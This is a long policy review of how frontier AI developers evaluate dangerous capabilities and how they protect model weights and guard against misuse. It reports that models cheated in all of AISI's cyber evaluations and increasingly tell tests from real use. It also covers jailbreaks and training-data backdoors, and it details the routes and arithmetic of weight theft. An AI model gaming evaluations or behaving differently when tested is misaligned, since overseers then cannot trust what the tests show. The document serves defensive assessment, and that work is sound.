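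Developers also have to keep the comparison with existing tools current. AISI found in 2026 that recent models with published weights perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. As the freely available tools improve, a closed model's marginal risk falls, even though the total danger has grown. If every developer compared its model only with its competitors' latest releases, each could truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total kept growing. Also comparing each model with the tools available at a fixed earlier date would reveal this growth.

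### Three kinds of test and what they miss

**Automated tests** give a model fixed questions or tasks, and software scores the results. They are cheap, so NIST suggests using them first to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, then moving to more expensive tests if the results are unclear or worrying. A model that fails an easy version of a task will probably fail the hard one. This reasoning is becoming less useful in biology and chemistry, where leading models often match experts on the easier tasks.

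A single question can't measure how much a model would help a user who spends hours correcting mistakes and trying again. Scores also depend on the test's settings. When AISI raised the limits on how much computing power AI agents could use, their measured ability and the apparent pace of progress changed. AISI found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a high score may come partly from exploiting a loophole in the test.

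In **expert red-teaming**, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge whether it would work. They can find problems that nobody thought to write a test question about. But specialists know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong, so they may get more out of a model than a beginner would. Red-teaming also usually lacks a comparison group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-teaming can prove a dangerous answer is possible without showing that access to the model makes people more capable on average.

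**Uplift trials** directly measure how much a model helps by giving similar people the same task, some with the model and some with only ordinary tools. NIST recommends enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, time limits similar to those a real attacker would face, and attention to the best performers, because a few very capable people could pose a serious risk even when the average gain is small. The trials are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the time the results appear. Researchers must also use safe substitutes for the dangerous task, and volunteers may not try as hard as a committed attacker.

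The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use. This is a growing problem for all these methods because dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

### The novice biology trial

A trial by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley shows the value and limits of the third method. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each of them worked either with or without AI models throughout,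 usually on a single task.

The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. All participants could search the internet, but the comparison group had to avoid AI, including AI summaries in search results. The others could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

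Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but their confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so their ratio is larger than the ratio of the accuracies, which is still large at about 3.5.

Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight problem sets. On a test about human pathogens, they scored 41%, compared with 10% for novices without models and 31% for experts without AI. They also beat the experts on two of the three other sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the results don't show that novices could outperform an expert who had a whole day.

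The exception was a long virology design task, on which the comparison group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%. Participants had received the key research paper in advance, which removed much of the work a model could have done. The researchers had also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models help with that kind of problem.

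On many tests, models working alone did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. An uplift trial can therefore understate the danger, because people may learn to use the same models better. The models tested are also well over a year old.

The trial also overstates the danger because all the work took place on a computer. Answering a hard question about a laboratory procedure is different from carrying out the procedure, and the researchers say the models' effect on physical laboratory work remains an open question. They also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Some of these participants may have had trouble without mentioning it, so the figure doesn't show that the safeguards failed for all of them.

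### The test on a simulated company network

Cyber tests can come much closer to the real activity, because attacking a simulated network takes the same skills as attacking a real one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps.

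AISI then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. The network has stronger defences and no planted way in. AISI expected every model released in 2026 to fail against it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the fictional company's research, without hints or human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6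 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Several of the conditions favoured the models:

- AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks.
- A setup error let them reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. They skipped the stage of getting in from outside.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security staff watched or responded.
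- Some built-in Windows protections were off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services, which most companies now do.

Switching off the safeguards is appropriate for a test of capability, but the setup error is a more serious problem. The result is good evidence of what these models can do once they have a foothold, but much weaker evidence of whether they could gain one. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

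Other conditions probably limited the models' performance. AISI said that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve the results, and that the figures are a lower bound on what the models can do. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The test is therefore more relevant to the unsupervised attacks in the state laws than to the human-assisted ones that the EU Code also covers.

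*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a second evaluator, Irregular, includes tests on real software and hardware, graded by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top grade. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human judgments of difficulty don't reliably predict how hard a challenge will be for a model.

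### Turning results into capability thresholds

Most leading developers decide how to respond to test results by setting capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Each threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, and the company commits to stronger controls if a model reaches it. These include higher security levels for the weights and tighter safeguards. At a lower threshold, a company might limit some uses to verified customers, while at a high one it might not release the model publicly. Zhang notes that Anthropic chose not to release Mythos publicly because of its cyber abilities.

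Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use such thresholds but define them differently. Anthropic's lower threshold for CBRN weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, and the next covers models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Zhang and colleagues report that small uplift trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

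OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version of its framework, a model is High for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from moving. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, on its own, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

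Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its framework defines them by consequences. For example, a model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if the help it could give attackers with low to medium resources would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets alert thresholds below these levels to warn it before a model reaches them.

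DeepMind's definition is closest to what governments care about, but it is the hardest to test because it requires estimating real-world harm. OpenAI's cyber definition is easier to test, and AISI said its December result supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. Anthropic is clearer about which attackers it has in mind, but outsiders can rarely recruit a state weapons team for a trial.

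Because the companies' definitions differ, two models that each fall below their own developer's threshold may not be equally safe. All three companies also rely on judgement when the evidence is incomplete. Before it finished testing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, and it scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls to match. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes. It warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible", as Zhang reports.

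### A statistical threshold for CBRN uplift

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, propose replacing some of that judgement with rules fixed before a trial begins. Their rules specify who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the trial must cover, and how large a difference must be to count as "material uplift".

In a trial of the method on an unreleased frontier model, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for invented scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group planned with internet access only. A second had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

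Uplift counts as material only if it passes two tests on the same measure. The difference must be statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of comparisons, since some differences will appear by chance when there are many comparisons. It must also be at least 10% of the measure's range, which is 10 percentage points for an estimated chance of success. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. Three further criteria cover how expert the model's instructions are, how often it gives practical instructions, and whether the plans seem likely enough to succeed.

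| Weapon type | Material uplift | Plans with instructions rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |

Only the radiological plans met every criterion. In the chemical test, the model often gave expert-level instructions, but people using it did not produce materially better plans than people with a search engine. A red team that looked only at the model's answers could have warned of a risk that the comparison did not support.

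Fixing the rules in advance stops a company from moving the threshold after seeing an unwelcome result. But the proposal treats uplift as absent until a trial proves it, which favours the developer. Small trials often miss real effects, so a company that recruited fewer people would be more likely to pass. The proposal also requires a model to help with both new and revised plans before it counts as exceeding the limit, so a model that was very useful for starting from nothing could pass if it added little to finished plans. A stricter rule would require the company to show that even the highest plausible estimate of uplift was below the limit.

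After the radiological finding, Amazon trained the model further and updated the content filter, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a second round of tests. This result is good evidence about the product customers use, but it is less reassuring about a stolen copy, which would run without the filter.

### Do test scores overstate the danger?

Critics argue that these tests measure knowledge, while weapons also require materials, equipment and practical skill. NIST accepts much of this. It says that models help with only some of the tasks in a chain, and that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything a model does. An early trial by the research organisation RAND also supports the criticism. Teams planning a biological attack with a model did no better than teams with only the internet, though Gupta and colleagues point out that the trial used models from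 the summer of 2023. In Gupta's own study, nobody carried out the plans, so the chances of success in the table are experts' guesses.

A remaining barrier lowers the risk of an attack but doesn't cancel a model's contribution to it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attack needs three steps, and an amateur has a 20% chance of planning it properly, a 20% chance of completing production and a 5% chance of getting the materials. If the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is 0.2%. If a model raises the first chance to 80% and the second to 40% but doesn't change the third, the overall chance becomes 1.6%. The risk is eight times higher, although the critics are right that the attack will probably fail and that the materials are the main obstacle.

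The criticism is weakest for cyberattacks. They need little physical material, and attackers can repeat a successful method against thousands of targets. The main obstacle is defenders' work, which varies widely between organisations.

The main reply to the critics is that developers may have to act before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Developers face the same choice. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. No test had proved that they would, and proof might have come only from an attack. Models went from first completing an attack on AISI's easier network to repeatedly succeeding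 on its hardest in about eight months, which is little time for a company to redesign its security.

This reply doesn't justify every precaution, since some controls are expensive and keep out legitimate researchers. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety that grows with the severity and uncertainty of the harm. How easily a developer could correct a mistake also matters. It can tighten an output filter soon after a worrying result and loosen it if the worry turns out to be wrong. But it can't recover stolen weights, so protection against theft is the hardest control to justify delaying until the evidence is complete.

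## Protecting model weights from theft

A company can only guard the copies of its weights that it knows about, so this part of the review starts with an inventory. The inventory records where each copy is stored, which people and programs can read it, and what else a thief could use to rebuild the model.

### Listing the copies and who can read them

Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists five environments where a model needs protection: training, research, the company's own internal use, the public service, and sites where another organisation runs the model. Each can hold several copies. Developers save snapshots during training in case a machine fails, and a snapshot from the final week may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Some researchers still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, according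 to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI.

A reviewer can start with the storage team's own list of copies, but should also search every storage system for very large files and check the records of past large transfers. RAND counts extra, less secure copies among the routes that thieves use, and one forgotten copy can expose the weights even if all the others are well protected.

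For each copy of the weights, the inventory should distinguish people who can read the file from people who can only use the model through an interface, which is enough for most research. It should also list programs with access, because anyone who takes over the account that loads weights onto servers can read whatever that account can read.

The last part of the inventory covers training code, unpublished methods, passwords and encryption keys. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why the methods matter. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a year of progress was worth roughly a threefold increase in computing power. A thief needs computers, data and engineers to use stolen methods, whereas stolen weights provide a working model immediately,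 but the methods can be applied to every later model.

Methods are harder to protect than weights because many staff need to know them and some can be explained in a short conversation. A company might reasonably aim for strong protection for its weights and accept less for its methods.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each security level is the protection that would probably stop attacks in the class with the same number.

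| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Examples | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | One person with some training, for days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| **OC2** | One capable professional, for weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| **OC3** | Ten experienced professionals, for months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
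| **OC4** | 100 specialists, for a year, with a state's resources | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| **OC5** | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

To decide which controls belong at each level, RAND catalogued 38 routes to the weights, from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned the defence against a route to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight routes were infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so the defences against them first appear at SL4. The levels are cumulative, and the number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4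 and eight at SL5.

The scores describe a single operation. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 88%. A company that attracts many attackers therefore needs more protection than the score for one attack suggests.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that has implemented every control on the SL3 list still has to show that its controls would stop a criminal syndicate.

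### What has changed since 2024

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended this scale to training methods and listed 44 attack routes. Six of these, such as coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, are specific to methods. Their experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these routes depend on the defender's mistakes.

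*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest level into detailed requirements. It is a preliminary draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The draft focuses on buildings, chips and staff programmes that take years to prepare, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

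Attackers can now also use AI. RAND defined its classes of attacker by their human staff and budgets, and gave amateurs a budget of $1,000. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened test network for well under that amount, although the test conditions helped it. Models with published weights are only months behind, so criminals may soon have similar help without safeguards. A reviewer should score the attack routes again, assuming that every class of attacker has a capable model.

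The controls below fall into much the same families as those in the EU Code's Appendix 4.

### Sites and hardware

Physical controls stop a thief from walking in, planting a device or leaving with a drive. RAND includes guarded data centres and visitor logs at SL2, and regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices at SL3. At SL5, Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded rooms that block the faint radio signals computers give off, and entrances with two interlocking doors so nobody can slip in behind an employee. Guards would have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away.

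The best test is to hire a team to attempt a break-in. They might pose as repair staff, follow an employee through a door, or leave a harmless device in a server rack and see how long it stays there. The device should look ordinary, because a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a machine.

Physical security is often weakest where the developer doesn't control the building. In a rented data centre, the landlord's staff may hold keys and let in their own contractors. The developer then needs a contract that allows it to test physical security itself or see the results of the landlord's tests.

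### Access and two-person approval

Access controls help prevent someone with a stolen password from directly reaching the weights. Some experts RAND consulted said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. An interface that lets researchers run the model without copying it considerably eases this conflict.

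Anthropic's October 2024 plans for tight access to model weights included replacing staff's permanent high-level access with temporary access (Anthropic, 2026). To get it, staff would have to use a hardware security key, state a reason and obtain a colleague's approval.

To test access, a reviewer works out which files every account can reach, including through permissions it inherits from groups. A tester then signs in as an ordinary researcher and tries to read the weights, and tries again with the account of someone who has left. Common failures include passwords in shared code and programs with broad permissions that will fetch a file for any user who requests it.

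Two-person approval protects against an employee who is corrupt, careless or under threat, and against an intruder with one stolen account. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it by splitting secret keys between two people, so that neither can act alone. Attempting an action with only one approval tests whether the system enforces the rule, but not whether people review requests carefully. A tester should also submit a plausible request with no good reason behind it and see whether colleagues approve it, since people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Testers can also check whether one administrator can switch off the rule.

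### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption makes a stolen drive or an intercepted transfer useless without the key. But a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder who controls the computer may then be able to read them from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to protect model weights while they are in use. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrators can't read. Before it receives the decryption key, the processor sends a key service a signed report of the software it is running, a step called attestation. If someone has altered the software, the service doesn't release the key.

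RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips depend on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and vendors do not claim that their commercial products resist physical attacks. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

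A tester can change one line of the approved software and check that the key service refuses to release the key that decrypts the weights. The tester can also try to read the protected memory from an administrator's account. Neither test would detect an old unencrypted copy of the weights stored elsewhere, or a flaw in the approved software that leaks the weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

The largest models take up terabytes, while prompts and answers are tiny, so a cap on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights without blocking normal use. Copying a 2-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 231 days at 100 kilobytes per second. RAND puts hardware-enforced caps at security level 4 (SL4) because an intruder who controls the software could remove a software-only cap.

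Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a network with no outside connections. A physical limit would restrict outgoing data even if the other defences failed, and larger transfers would require encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this might make training one model across several distant sites infeasible.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about caps on outgoing data, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a public service produces a million tokens (pieces of words) per second, at about four bytes each. A cap that allowed this traffic would also let a thief copy 2 terabytes of weights in under six days, or about a day and a half if the thief first compressed them to a quarter of their size. If the service were split among 100 enclaves, each capped at a hundredth of the total, stealing an uncompressed copy from any one of them would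 take about 19 months. But a thief inside all 100 could take a different piece from each and finish in under six days.

Caps on outbound data therefore suit internal research systems better than busy public services. A reviewer should add up the data that can leave by every route, assume that a thief would compress the weights, and have testers try to send out a dummy file of the same size as the compressed weights, including by disguising it as ordinary model answers.

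### Suppliers

A thief can also attack one of the developer's trusted suppliers. RAND expects an SL3 developer to monitor its whole supply chain, including air conditioners. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks through open-source software components as highly feasible at every skill level, but hardware tampering as much harder for amateurs.

Anthropic planned to scan every incoming software package and require a record of its origin. A reviewer can test such a control by publishing a harmless package under the name of one the company uses internally and checking whether the company's systems install it instead. Scanning may still miss a genuine update from a supplier that has been hacked. If that happens, an up-to-date list of the software on each machine helps show which machines to isolate.

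Outside data can also carry attacks, such as text that trains a model to misbehave when it receives a certain signal. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area for screening, but they concede that current detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

### Staff vetting

RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insider threats deserve significant effort. Vetting helps a company avoid giving access to someone who already works for a rival or a foreign government. Later checks may reveal that an employee's circumstances have changed.

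Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of employee vetting, from basic background checks to interviews with the employee and their referees. Only people in the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they would always have to go in pairs. They describe this as the closest a private company can come to a government security clearance, but leave open whether it is sufficient.

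A reviewer can check that vetting is complete for a sample of people with access to the weights, and that former employees lost access on the day they left. The reviewer can also have someone pose as a recruiter and offer staff money for technical details, to see whether they report the contact. Vetting can't rule out a first offence, and a foreign intelligence service may threaten an employee's family years after the checks. Close monitoring of staff can catch more, but it intrudes on their privacy, so lawyers should help design it.

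### Logging and detection

Logs and alarms help detect thefts that other controls fail to prevent. Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights as traps. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so any alarm they trigger deserves immediate attention. RAND puts such traps at SL3. At SL4 it adds hardware protection for the logs, since an intruder may first try to erase the evidence.

In the most useful test, a tester copies a dummy file while the reviewer times how long it takes for an alarm to sound, for a person to look, and for someone to cut the connection. A thief can copy a 100-gigabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds, so an alarm that someone reads an hour later records the theft but can't stop it. Detection therefore prevents little theft unless other controls slow the thief down.

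Patient attackers can also stay below the alarm's threshold. RAND notes that most advanced, long-running intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

### What developers promise for each danger

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is unusually explicit about which security level each danger requires, and why. Version 3.1, from April 2026, moved CBRN and cyber from level 2 to a new "level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

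| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Give people with low to medium resources severe CBRN uplift | 2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the people who gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
| Add severe harm through cyberattacks | 2+ | States may want the model, but defenders can adapt, and stronger security slows innovation |
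| Manipulate people on a large scale | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly and society has other defences |
| Substantially speed up AI progress | 3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models |
| Fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams | 4 | The consequences could be catastrophic, but the whole field must adopt this level |

The reasoning on CBRN has a weak point, because the person who steals the weights may not be the one who uses them. A skilled gang or an angry employee could steal and publish the weights, and an amateur with no hacking ability could then download them. The measures against insiders at level 2+ partly address this. But Google mentions measures to prevent "unilateral access", or access by one person acting alone, only at level 3. Under Google's own scale, a model that could help amateurs with biological weapons might not need two-person approval.

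The reasoning about cyber risk depends on defenders adapting quickly, which is plausible for a large technology company but less so for a hospital with old software and few security staff.

Google says its levels match RAND's goals and principles, not RAND's lists of controls. Readers therefore cannot assume from "Level 3" in Google's framework that RAND's SL3 controls are in place. Google can also accept weaker security if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

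Anthropic has its own scale, on which the ASL-3 Security Standard was the set of protections required once a model reached certain capability thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop a senior researcher with extensive access. A reviewer would need Anthropic's definition of "sophisticated" to tell whether ASL-3 also covered that person.

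Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old version committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, and GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has separate sections for industry-wide recommendations and the company's own safety roadmap, so a reviewer should treat only the company's own commitments as promises.

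OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version appears in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, uses the grades High and Critical to describe how dangerous a model is. Because these grades don't show which attackers OpenAI can stop, as a RAND level would, a reviewer of its controls has to assess that separately.

An outside comparison found most of these promises vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk treatment, which includes protection against theft, was 21%. A framework that combined the best commitments from every company would have scored 54%. The study predates the 2026 revisions and scored published commitments, so a company with good security but a vague document would score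 badly. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary in early 2026.

### Known breaches

RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had shared LLaMA's weights with outside researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Both cases show why the inventory must include copies held by other organisations. They are weaker evidence about models whose weights a company does not share.

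Outsiders have also broken into companies that now build frontier models. In Operation Aurora, hackers used targeted phishing to steal trade secrets from Google and other US companies. The Lapsus$ group later took source code from Microsoft. Attackers could also reach an AI developer through an employee's personal computer. A breach at the password manager LastPass started that way, through a flaw in media software that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

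Attacks are almost certainly more common than the public record shows. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A developer with no known thefts may have good security or may have failed to notice a theft.

### Can a company stop a determined state on its own?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, also argue that states pose threats that no single company can handle. They want governments to share secret intelligence about attackers, help vet staff, and pay for protection that makes no commercial sense for companies to buy. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, similarly argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem. A company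 weighs its own losses from a theft, but much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

These are not independent opinions. Sella Nevo is an author of all three works and of the study of training methods. The priorities paper has several authors who work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and it discloses that some of its recommendations could expand the firm's market. Even so, it is hard to dispute the central claim that no private company can match a billion-dollar operation backed by a state's surveillance powers.

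Government help does not guarantee security, since RAND's examples of severe breaches include some at US intelligence agencies. Going beyond SL2 is still worthwhile despite the strength of the top attackers. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few they prioritise most. A state would probably have to use one of those few operations against a developer at SL4, which would also be well protected against criminals and most insiders.

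### Is the cost justified when similar weights are public?

Strong security is expensive and slows research. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, stealing a closed one adds little harm, and the money spent protecting it might do more good elsewhere. Google accepts part of this argument and may lower its recommended security level for a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.

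The argument is sound for a particular danger at a particular time, but only if reviewers compare the models on that danger. Two models with similar average test scores may differ greatly in biology. Reviewers should also compare the models with their safeguards off. A stolen model can also reveal some of the methods used to make it, which a public model of similar ability may not share.

Even a short lead over public models can be worth protecting. If public models match a closed model's hacking ability six months later, defenders with early access to the closed model have six months to find and fix flaws in their software. They would lose that time if the weights were stolen on the first day.

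Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could also lower standards across the industry. If each company needs to be only as secure as its competitors, one company's weak protection gives the others a reason to relax their own.

The argument is least useful to the developer with the most capable model, because no comparable weights are public. A developer also can't wait until it takes the lead to start work on SL4 or SL5, because secure buildings and new chip features take years to prepare.

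## Preventing misuse by people with ordinary access

A detailed answer to a dangerous question might run to 2,000 words, or about 12 kilobytes of text. A cap on outgoing data wouldn't stop it, because the company's servers send answers of that size all day. Someone trying to build a weapon can therefore get help from the public product through an ordinary account, even if the company guards the model's weights perfectly.

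Misuse of this kind already happens. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of safeguards by the research group FAR.AI, cites cases in which lone attackers used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, and states used them for hacking. A reviewer can examine the safeguards against such misuse in the order they apply to a request.

### Account and identity checks

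An email address and a payment card let the company ban a customer's account, but they reveal little about the customer. Asking for an identity document deters people who want to stay anonymous and helps investigators later. It also puts off honest customers and leaves the company holding sensitive documents, so it makes most sense for access to a model's more dangerous abilities.

Sign-up checks rarely stop an organised group. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes efforts to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers on an industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts. To test the checks, a reviewer can have staff open accounts with invented details, count how many stay open, and see whether the company notices that the same people run them all.

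### Vetted access and the case of Claude Mythos

A request for a way into a hospital's network is routine from a security tester the hospital has hired but criminal from almost anyone else, and both may use the same words. Developers that offer vetted access therefore check the person and the organisation before unlocking the model's ability to help with such requests.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public for fear of misuse and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The company said the model could find severe flaws in all the main operating systems and browsers, and that one such flaw had gone unnoticed for almost 30 years, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders find and fix such flaws first.

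The programme started with about 50 partners, including technology, cybersecurity and financial firms. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic announced about 150 more in June, in over 15 countries. That month the company also released one underlying model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic has since set up separate verification programmes for security work and for the life sciences.

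Each new partner adds people who could misuse the restricted model or lose a password. If 200 organisations each gave 20 employees access, 4,000 people could use it. The Mistral leak showed that one partner can undo a careful release. A reviewer should check what evidence applicants must provide, whether access belongs to named people, how quickly it ends when they leave, and whether the company still monitors approved users.

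Vetting also tends to favour large, well-known organisations. A small hospital may need the help more than a bank does, but will find it harder to get onto the list.

### Trained refusal

A model's training may lead it to refuse a harmful request from an ordinary account. Some developers also train models to reason about the company's rules before answering. Timm and colleagues recommend training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user can't simply tell the model to ignore its rules. They also note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason more, because they have more opportunity to recognise a disguised request.

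Models learn to refuse harmful requests from training examples, and they can fail to refuse requests that look different from them. A reviewer should test refusals with the filters switched off, to see how the model behaves when a filter fails.

### Filters on requests and answers

Many developers also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and each answer. Anthropic has published unusually detailed rules for the classifiers that cover cybersecurity on Fable 5:

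| Type of request | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| **High-risk dual use** | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until the company can better confirm who is asking |
| **Low-risk dual use** | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
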